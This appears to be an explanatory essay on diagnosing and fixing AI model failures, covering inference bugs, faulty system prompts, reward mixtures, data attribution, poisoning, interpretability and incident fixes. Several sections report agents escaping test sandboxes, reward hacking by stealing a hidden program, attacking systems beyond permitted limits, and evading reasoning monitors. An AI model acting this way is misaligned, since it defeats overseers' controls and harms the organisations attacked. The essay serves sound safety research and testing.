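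In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPUs occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. They later found that two parts of the calculation rounded numbers differently and so ranked different tokens first. In August they corrected this and removed the workaround, believing they had solved the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether it failed also depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

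This last bug can fairly be called a root cause for Claude Haiku 3.5. It is reasonable to infer that it was one for Opus 3, and it was only possibly one for Sonnet 4. Engineers isolated the bug in a short test program, which gave correct results on ordinary processors, and confirmed that it had affected Haiku 3.5. User complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with the bug. The engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 after extensive investigation, and they undid the change there as a precaution.

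Anthropic gives several reasons for the slow diagnosis. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, as the support agent does in 39 of 40 misreadings. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also looked random. An investigator who assumed that language models sometimes write nonsense, with no further explanation needed, would have left three repairable bugs in place.

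### Faults in the instructions

On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began inserting remarks about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects, including a baseball player's performance. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's explanation. According to xAI, somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, bypassing the usual review, and the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI didn't publish the altered wording or explain how the change bypassed review.

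The prompt change probably did cause the behaviour, which appeared suddenly, across all subjects, on the day of the change. xAI restored the earlier prompt, and a week later Grok was answering questions about South Africa from mainstream academic sources, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). xAI reported no experiment comparing the two prompts, though one would have been quick to run.

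The Decoder also gives a reason to doubt that the prompt explains everything Grok did. xAI had admitted to an earlier unauthorised change that kept Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as sources of misinformation. After xAI removed that instruction, Grok's answers on the subject stayed softer than before the change, so something else, such as further training, may have been influencing them. On 15 May Grok also questioned how many Jews the Nazis had murdered. The Decoder thinks this could have been a side effect of the same altered prompt, but xAI didn't say whether it was.

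xAI did run experiments after a second failure that July, when Grok praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that a software update had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI tested the instructions by ablation, which means removing parts to see what changes, and blamed three lines. They told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging. This is the right kind of test. But the company published no failure rates, so nobody outside can tell whether one line would have been enough or the harm needed all three.

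Anthropic investigated a similar problem in its programming tool in April 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction, added on 16 April, that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction for weeks beforehand and found no harm. After users complained, it removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

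A single bad result among many tests could be chance, though the same drop in two models makes that less likely. Anthropic believes the instruction harmed performance in combination with other prompt changes. Removing the instruction from the finished prompt tests it in that combination, whereas adding it to an older prompt might have shown no effect.

The same investigation found a bug that would have misled anyone studying the model alone. To reduce computation, the program was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. From 26 March it also cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. An investigator reading a transcript that still showed the deleted reasoning would have blamed the model for ignoring it. Anthropic took more than a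 week to find and confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce.

### Rewards that favoured the wrong answers

A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text and then adjusts it in shorter stages. One stage, fine-tuning, trains the model on a smaller set of examples, such as ideal answers. In another, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score usually combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

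OpenAI changed this mixture for the GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Thumbs-up ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

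The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how changes that look harmless separately can do this. It lists the extra reward a flattering answer gets over a frank one, and a negative total trains the model towards frankness.

| Training setup | Primary signal | User ratings | Another change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | −3 | not used | not used | −3 |
| With user ratings only | −3 | +2 | not used | −1 |
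| With the other change only | −3 | not used | +2 | −1 |
| With both | −3 | +2 | +2 | +1 |

A company that tested each change separately would find the model frank both times. If it later asked which change was the root cause, it would find that removing either one solves the problem. In this example, both changes are necessary causes, as Richard Cook would expect.

OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model on 28 April. This removed every change at once, so it is evidence that the cause was somewhere in the update, but it doesn't identify which part. The three changes that OpenAI names could be combined in eight ways, but the company describes results only for the version with none of them and the version with all of them. In what it calls an early assessment, it says only that each change "may have" contributed. Ezell and colleagues observe that the cause wasn't obvious even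 to OpenAI, which had the weights, the data and the full training history.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors to a particular reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 percent more often. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". That setting accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin", so the mentions were about 78 times as common per response as with other settings.

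The system prompt for OpenAI's Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which could have explained the habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures without any fault in training. So OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it examined, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher. As goblins became more common during training with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present. OpenAI thinks the habit also reinforced itself, because the company used text written by its models as examples in later training.

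OpenAI had much better evidence here than it had for the flattery. It identified one signal, showed that the signal favoured the behaviour, and showed that the behaviour grew while the signal was in use. GPT-5.5 provides some further support. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, so the prompt alone can't explain the habit.

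OpenAI doesn't report training two models that differed only in the reward. It removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data, so a later model that didn't mention goblins wouldn't show which measure had worked. OpenAI doesn't explain why a reward for nerdy playfulness gave higher scores to text that mentioned goblins.

### Searching the training data

OpenAI could search for the word "goblin", but the support agent's misreading has no such search term, because "archive" and "remove" occur in a great many harmless documents. Data attribution methods try to estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output.

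The best-known method, the influence function, comes from statistics. It estimates how an output would change if the developer removed one example and trained the model again, without doing the training:

change in f ≈ (1/n) × ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here f is the quantity under investigation, such as the logarithm of the probability of the misreading, z is the training example and n is the number of examples. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) measures how the model's error on that example changes when each weight changes slightly, and ∇f measures the same for f. H is a table describing how the average error over all the training data curves as the weights change. If the result is strongly negative, removing the example would make the misreading less likely, so the example may have contributed to it.

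Influence estimates are more trustworthy for a few documents in a huge collection than for a suspicious batch that made up much of a small fine-tuning set. Suppose a model has a single weight, and it learns the average of n numbers. Removing the number z shifts the average by (average − z)/(n − 1), and the influence formula gives (average − z)/n. With a million numbers, the two are practically equal. But if an investigator removes half of the numbers together, the formula gives only half of the true change.

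Researchers have to approximate the formula for a real language model, because H would have billions of rows and columns and because the formula assumes the error has reached its minimum, while training stops before that point. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this for models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They found that the influence behind a typical output was spread over many documents, so an investigator shouldn't expect the method to trace a failure to a single document. The method also only estimates what retraining would do, so a finding that rests on it alone is still a hypothesis.

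A developer can also compare checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. If the misreading is rare in one copy and common in the next, something in the training between them probably caused it. Each test can halve the range, so ten tests are enough to locate the change among 1,000 copies, assuming the behaviour appears once and stays. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 mentions that copies from different points in training had different strengths, with some doing better on questions about biological and chemical weapons and others on computer security. Several tasks and rewards may also have been in use during the interval that the search identifies.

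The direct way to test whether particular training data caused a failure is to retrain the model without that data. Because training is partly random, even models trained on identical data differ somewhat, so the developer needs to train several models with the suspect data and several without it. Developers can afford to do this for a short fine-tuning stage, but not to repeat the whole training of a leading model to explain a single minor failure. Researchers therefore run such tests on smaller models or restart training from a late checkpoint, so the results may not apply to the original model.

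### Causes that a search would miss

Even a developer who has every training document and can afford to retrain the model must choose which documents to suspect, and several experiments show that the obvious choices can be misleading.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't warn the user. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave alarming answers about 20 percent of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did, so by the formula for p₁ and p₀, all of these answers are attributable to the fine-tuning. But an investigator who had only the answers would search the training data for text about enslaving humans and find nothing relevant.

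The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but in these examples the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. That model gave almost no alarming answers. Insecure code alone was therefore not the cause, and a search that flagged every insecure program would also have flagged the harmless dataset.

Part of the explanation may also lie in earlier training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) successfully used a model's activations on particular questions before this kind of fine-tuning to predict how badly it would answer them afterwards. The narrow data brings out the bad behaviour, but its form depends on what the model was like before fine-tuning.

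A trait can also pass from one model to another through data that looks unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the original experiments by Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025). They told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes developed the same obsession. In one test, GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal in 12 percent of answers before the training and in more than 60 percent after it, so at least 80 percent of the later owl answers depended on the numbers. The effect disappeared when teacher and student started from different base models.

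The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. If that is right, the effect may matter little when developers train all of a model's weights. The researchers couldn't check how the OpenAI models in the original work had learned the trait, because OpenAI gives no details of its fine-tuning procedure, so they concentrated on open-weight models.

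The dispute matters for cases like the goblins, where OpenAI filtered out training data that contained creature words. Its own models had written some of that data. If a model can pick up a habit from text that never mentions it, a word filter could leave some of the cause in place. Nobody has shown that this happened with the goblins, but the possibility is a reason to test a cleaned dataset by training a model on it as well as reading it.

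Very small amounts of data can matter as well. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained 72 models on data that included poisoned documents, written to make the models produce gibberish after a certain trigger word. The attack worked with 250 documents on every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the tokens in the largest model's training data. The attack didn't work reliably with 100 documents.

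That model trained on about 260 billion tokens. If the ordinary documents averaged 1,000 tokens, there were about 260 million of them, and roughly one in a million was poisoned. Someone who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing a poisoned one. An investigator who knows the trigger word can find all 250 poisoned documents with a text search. The model behaves normally when the trigger is absent from the prompt, so resampling on ordinary prompts would reveal nothing.

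The gibberish was a harmless stand-in, and it isn't clear that so few documents could teach a model something more complicated, such as misreading one kind of ticket. But the experiment shows that a single, removable cause can be too small to find by sampling the data. That counts against the claim that AI failures have no defect to repair, at least for deliberate attacks.

### Tracing a failure to features inside the model

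Because the training data may not reveal the cause, some researchers start from the model's activations. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), Tom Dupre la Tour and Dan Mossing of OpenAI test one way of doing this. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to describe a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Their list typically has two million items, called latents or features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic.

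They want to know which latents made a bad answer likely. The exact method would be to set each latent to its average value in turn and see how much less likely the answer becomes, but that requires a separate run for every latent. They estimate the effect instead:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

In this formula, a stands for the activations at one token of the prompt, ā for their average over many prompts, and d for the latent's direction. The gradient g measures how the model's loss on the answer, the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, changes when the activations change slightly. A latent scores highly if it is more active than usual and its activity makes the answer more likely.

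For the support ticket, suppose a latent is 4 units above its average at the phrase "clear out", and each extra unit lowers the loss on the wrong description by 0.2. Then δ is 0.8, so resetting the latent would make the wrong description less likely by a factor of e^0.8, or about 2.2. Suppose each extra unit also raises the loss on the correct description by 0.1, which gives a δ of −0.4. The two scores differ by 1.2, so the latent has raised the odds of the wrong description over the correct one by a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3.

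Comparing a bad answer with a good one to the same prompt cancels out whatever the two have in common. Resampling provides the pairs of answers. If the support agent misreads its ticket once in 50 runs, collecting 35 misreadings would take about 1,750 runs, and each could stop once the agent had described the request. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using answers that the model itself produced, for much the same reason that Macar and colleagues distrust handwritten edits.

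They tried the method on two models. One had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly, and they collected 35 pairs of answers from it. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they collected 148 pairs from it. For each model, they picked the 100 highest-scoring latents.

The scores are estimates, and the formula becomes unreliable if a latent's effect doesn't grow in proportion to its activity. So the researchers tested each of the 100 latents by steering the model, adding or subtracting the latent's direction while the model wrote, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. Suppressing many of the latents made the faulty models behave better, and adding them made a separate, well-behaved model behave worse. Steering worked more often, and had larger effects on average, with latents chosen by score than with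 those chosen only because they were more active in the faulty model than in the well-behaved one.

The same latent ranked first in both studies. Adding it increased misalignment by 53 percent in one and undesirable endorsement by 40 percent in the other. It responds to heated political argument, and the words it makes most likely include "outrage" and "unacceptable", so the researchers call it the "provocative" feature.

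Steering gives causal evidence for this explanation, which answers the objection that Karvonen, Ong and colleagues raised against tools that only read activations. Adding a feature until a good model misbehaves shows that the feature can cause the behaviour, though possibly at a strength that never occurs in use. Suppressing the feature in the faulty model is closer to the test of removal, because it shows that the behaviour depended on the feature.

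The method also doesn't identify what in training made the model use the feature in the wrong places. For the model trained on bad health information, the cause was known in advance. For the support agent, a feature that linked "clear out" with deletion would explain the misreading better than the transcript does, but the provider would still have to find out where the link came from. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes using sparse-autoencoder features and other interpretability tools alongside a review of the training data.

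### When a factor counts as the root cause

Suppose the support agent's provider suspects 3,000 practice dialogues from a contractor, in which staff say "clear out" when they mean "delete". The provider returns to the last checkpoint before the model saw these dialogues and repeats the remaining training several times with them and several times without. The misreading rate averages 1 in 50 with them and 1 in 500 without, and removing 3,000 other dialogues chosen at random makes no difference. By the formula, at least 90 percent of the misreadings depended on the contractor's dialogues. The provider can fairly call them the cause, although something else must cause the misreadings that still occur without them.

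Without those training runs, the provider would have only a suspicious dataset and a convincing account of how it could lead to the failure. OpenAI's explanation of the flattery rests on this kind of evidence. Its explanation of the goblins is better supported but also lacks the decisive test. Both may well be correct. An incident report should list them as probable causes, as the NTSB does without claiming proof, and say which comparison is missing.

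A root cause is usually also defined as the earliest factor, which is harder to establish. The dialogues exist because the contractor gave its staff poor guidance, and the provider accepted them because nobody checked. Each of these is a possible cause that can be tested separately, but there will always be an earlier one. A workable rule is to stop at the earliest factor that somebody has removed and to label anything before it a hypothesis. The random draw never qualifies under this rule, because changing the seed does not change the failure rate.

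How far back an investigation can trace a cause depends on what the investigator can change. The model's provider can test the training data. The company that runs the agent can test the ticket's wording, its own instructions and its program code. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could test neither the research model nor its training, so they could have established by experiment only causes outside the model that led the attack.

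## Whether a corrective recommendation can be shown to work

Removing a suspected cause in an experiment is easier than keeping it out of a product in daily use. In aviation, the remedy is often a named part or procedure. When the FAA ordered a new rudder system for the 737, its directive specified the aircraft, the work and the deadline. Airlines have to record such work for every aircraft, so an inspector can pick any 737 in a fleet and check whether it has the new parts.

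An AI developer can train a model further, change its instructions, add a filter or a monitor, restrict what the model may do, or withdraw it. It can apply most of these remedies to every copy on its own servers within days. OpenAI, for example, began restoring the earlier GPT-4o three days after releasing a flattering version. But somebody still has to check that the remedy is in place everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes filters that were missing from contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Good test results for those filters would not have applied to those chats.

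Some remedies need hardly any testing. If the support company removes the agent's deletion tool, anyone can confirm from the agent's permissions that it can no longer delete a record. New instructions, a filter or further training only make a deletion less likely. Further training can also change how the model does every other task, whereas replacing an aircraft's rudder valve does not change how its landing gear works.

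### Counting clean runs

If the company rewrites the instructions, runs the ticket n times and sees no deletion, it can claim with 95 percent confidence that the true deletion rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it holds because a failure with rate p has a 95 percent chance of appearing within about 3/p runs.

The support agent needs about 6,000 runs without a failure before the company can claim a failure rate below 1 in 2,000, the original rate. Claiming a rate below 1 in 20,000 takes about 60,000 such runs, or a day and a half on the server that Gond and colleagues measured. Even then, an operator with a million tickets like this one every month could lose 50 records a month, down from 500.

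Good fixes often fail this test. If the new instructions cut the rate to 1 in 20,000, the company would expect three deletions in 60,000 runs and would have only a 5 percent chance of seeing none. For that chance to reach 80 percent, the true rate would have to be about 1 in 270,000. A company that sees one deletion can extend the test to 95,000 runs. If it sees no more deletions, the result supports the same claim, because one failure in n runs puts the upper limit on the rate at about 4.7/n.

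If the test is repeated, every attempt must be reported, not only the clean one. An unchanged agent passes the 6,000-run test 5 percent of the time, so it has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

Testing a safeguard separately can take much less work. To check the earlier assumption that an employee who confirms deletions catches 19 of every 20 wrong ones, the company could plant 60 wrong deletions in the queue. If the employee catches them all, the rule of three puts the share of misses below 1 in 20. That supports the figure of 1 lost record in 40,000 tickets, which would otherwise take 120,000 clean runs to establish. The calculation assumes that the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as real ones and that the employee doesn't know a test is happening.

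### Replaying past conversations

The rule of three applies only to runs like those in the test. If the company reruns one ticket 60,000 times, it learns the failure rate for that ticket, but not for the untested wordings that next month's customers will use. A random sample of real tickets is a better test, and it also reduces the risk that a model recognises the test and behaves differently.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues turned this idea into a method for forecasting how a new OpenAI model will misbehave. They take real conversations with the previous model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then writes the next reply. Another model grades these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the researchers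 grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

A model asked to tell tests from real use classified at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. Replay was also better than OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Where the rate changed by at least half, replay was right about the direction in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts were right in 7.

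Its forecasts of the actual rates for GPT-5.4 were less reliable. The table gives five examples, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
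| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Someone who judged a fix for it by replay would have concluded that the problem had fallen by more than four-fifths, when it had tripled. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level, but they were more accurate for most categories whose rates changed by half or more.

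Williams and colleagues traced the largest errors mainly to differences between the replay software and the live service. They found this by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which should have reproduced its known rates. Before testing new instructions, the support company should likewise replay last month's tickets with the old ones. If this doesn't reproduce the known failure rate, a low rate with the new instructions isn't evidence that they work.

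Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and databases that have since changed. The researchers had a language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. When the model had only the conversation to work from, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. When it also had the original tool replies, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past replies and read-only network access, the figure rose to 49.5 percent. A judge that was guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time.

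Sampling still cannot reliably detect rare failures. The team sampled about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4 in deployment to look for new kinds of misbehaviour. Assuming that their search would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would have given 1 in 233,000, but only for a single kind and a search that never missed a case. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not show up in a replay of a million.

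Outsiders can run a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. This version predicted which of two models would do better 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### Evidence that training can reduce a failure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested remedies for ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and invented facts. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried each on a small model with about 30 minutes of training, and used the scores to plan the next attempt. The scores came from three to five public benchmarks per failure, and the researchers measured the share of the possible improvement:

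share closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

They combined the benchmarks by taking the geometric mean of the shares, which penalises uneven fixes. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third would score 43 percent, compared with an ordinary average of 63 percent. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

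The best methods closed from 26 percent of the gap (for flattery) to 96 percent (for gaming the measure of success). Because there were more than 150 attempts to fix most of the failures, the best result could be partly luck, so the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that developers can reduce common failures without first tracing them to particular training data. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already described an automated agent that reduced flattery, political bias and one way of getting around safety training.

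These are large reductions in frequent failures, but they don't necessarily make the failures rare. If a model fails half the questions in a benchmark, closing 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score still leaves it failing 1 in 50. Anthropic also acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The second limitation matters as much as the first because developers keep training their models.

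Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of the agents' 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score, which is the same mistake as repeating the 6,000-run test until it passes. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, as a company might tune its instructions to the one ticket it plans to rerun.

### Repairs that did not last

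A failure rate that falls after a change may rise again. Williams and colleagues sampled ChatGPT replies and found hateful content in 11 per 100,000 with GPT-5, 38 with GPT-5.1, 18 with GPT-5.2 and 39 with GPT-5.4. We can't tell from these figures whether a deliberate repair caused the drop with GPT-5.2, but it was gone by GPT-5.4. In a typical category, the rate also varied more while one model was in service than it changed between models. A company that compares deletions in the month before a fix with those in the month after could therefore mistake ordinary variation for success. Randomly assigning tickets to the old or new instructions during the same weeks would be a better test.

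A repair can also fail because the agents find another route. On 5 and 6 July 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took the compromised software store offline, removed the login details that agents had shared, and blocked the paths they had exploited. Three early attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt store failed. About 35 hours later an agent succeeded, and by the end of that day the message board was back. The repairs closed the routes that investigators had found, but the agents were still working on tasks they couldn't solve, and nobody had changed their tendency to search for a way out. The rule of three would not have helped, because it assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, whereas these agents learned from one another.

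Instructions can lose their effect within a single run. Anthropic now wants every prompt in a security test to state which systems the model may touch. But in its experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript, a reminder of the limits stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it came immediately before the next action, 55 percent when one turn separated them, and 40 percent when three turns did. The incident ran to almost 1,900 actions. Limits stated at the start might work differently, because the model had already chosen its course when the reminder appeared. Even so, a test of such an instruction should measure behaviour late in a run as well as early.

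Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in 69 percent of runs. A notice that access was forbidden reduced this to 23 percent, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. These percentages are consistent with 48 runs of each version. If there were 48, the true rate with the firmer note could still be as high as about 6 percent, by the rule of three.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in August 2026

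OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident includes a plan in four parts:

- **Security.** OpenAI is restricting outbound network access to approved destinations and running risky code in virtual machines, with two separate layers of network controls. Its own models will regularly try to break these defences.
- **Monitoring.** AI monitors will read the reasoning and actions of models in training and testing. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.
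- **Training.** OpenAI will add examples of safe behaviour early in training, penalise cheating and unsafe actions later on, and set thresholds for stepping in during a training run.
- **Incident response.** A new protocol will define which behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a run.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) appeared five days later, on 31 August. Anthropic had paused external security tests of unreleased models and moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. It added a classifier that blocks attempted escapes, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, becoming the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause (Nolan, 2026). Outside testers must now confirm that every task has a solution. They must also first have the model try to escape from the test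 environment, under supervision and without internet access.

The table sorts the main measures by how much each depends on knowing why the models misbehaved.

| Measure | Company | Does it depend on the cause? | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Both | No | Have models and people try to break out |
| Pausing or ending risky runs | Both | No | Hold drills and time the response |
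| Monitors and blocking classifiers | Both | No, but they must recognise the behaviour | Run them on recorded incidents and on harmless runs |
| Training on safe behaviour | Both | No, but developers must know which behaviour to correct | Use hidden tests before and after, and again after later training |
| Stating limits in every prompt | Anthropic | Partly, since it assumes that unclear limits contributed | Resample with and without the statement, including late in a run |
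| Checking that tasks have solutions | Anthropic | Yes, it assumes that impossible tasks encourage overstepping | Compare the rates on solvable and unsolvable tasks |
| Repairing training that rewards cheating | Both | Yes, it assumes that models learned the behaviour there | Train similar models with and without the faulty environments |

The isolation measures have the clearest justification, since both companies' incidents required internet access. OpenAI also reports that models' tendency to attack infrastructure in its security test can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with its products' instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI calls some of these results preliminary, and it changed the instructions and software together, so the comparison doesn't show which one helped. A hundredfold drop could also leave a rate of 0.5 percent if it started at 50 percent, or 0.01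 percent if it started at 1 percent.

Recorded transcripts are a good way to test monitors because nobody has to make the failure happen again. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But a different tool had already detected suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents that were using the software store as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. A better detector would not have changed that decision, but the 30-minute rule might have.

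Anthropic's results show the risk of relying on one type of monitor. Its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but the monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed Mythos 5's attack, the worst of them, because they accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. US Rep. Casar's office published a letter objecting that Anthropic began its review only two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's systems would ever have caught the problem on their own. The later tests answer part of that objection, but only for monitors that Anthropic built after it knew what to look for.

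The measures that depend on a suspected cause have some experimental support. OpenAI found that tasks no model had ever solved made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. It also searched its training records and found rewards for the wrong behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program by sending inputs to a hidden copy and studying the outputs. The agent instead got into the place where OpenAI kept the copy, submitted the original as its own work and received the reward. Similar out-of-bounds probing became more common during part of the training of the model behind most of the attack.

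Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several publicly available models misbehaved to the same degree. Faulty training environments can therefore produce this behaviour. But the experiment used a high concentration of them, so it doesn't show how much of Mythos 5's behaviour came from the few that slipped through review.

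Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause. The behaviour did not become more common during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training environments weren't directly rewarding it. Adding more environments that train for good behaviour still reduced it on a test kept out of training, so Anthropic could show that a remedy had some benefit without explaining the failure.
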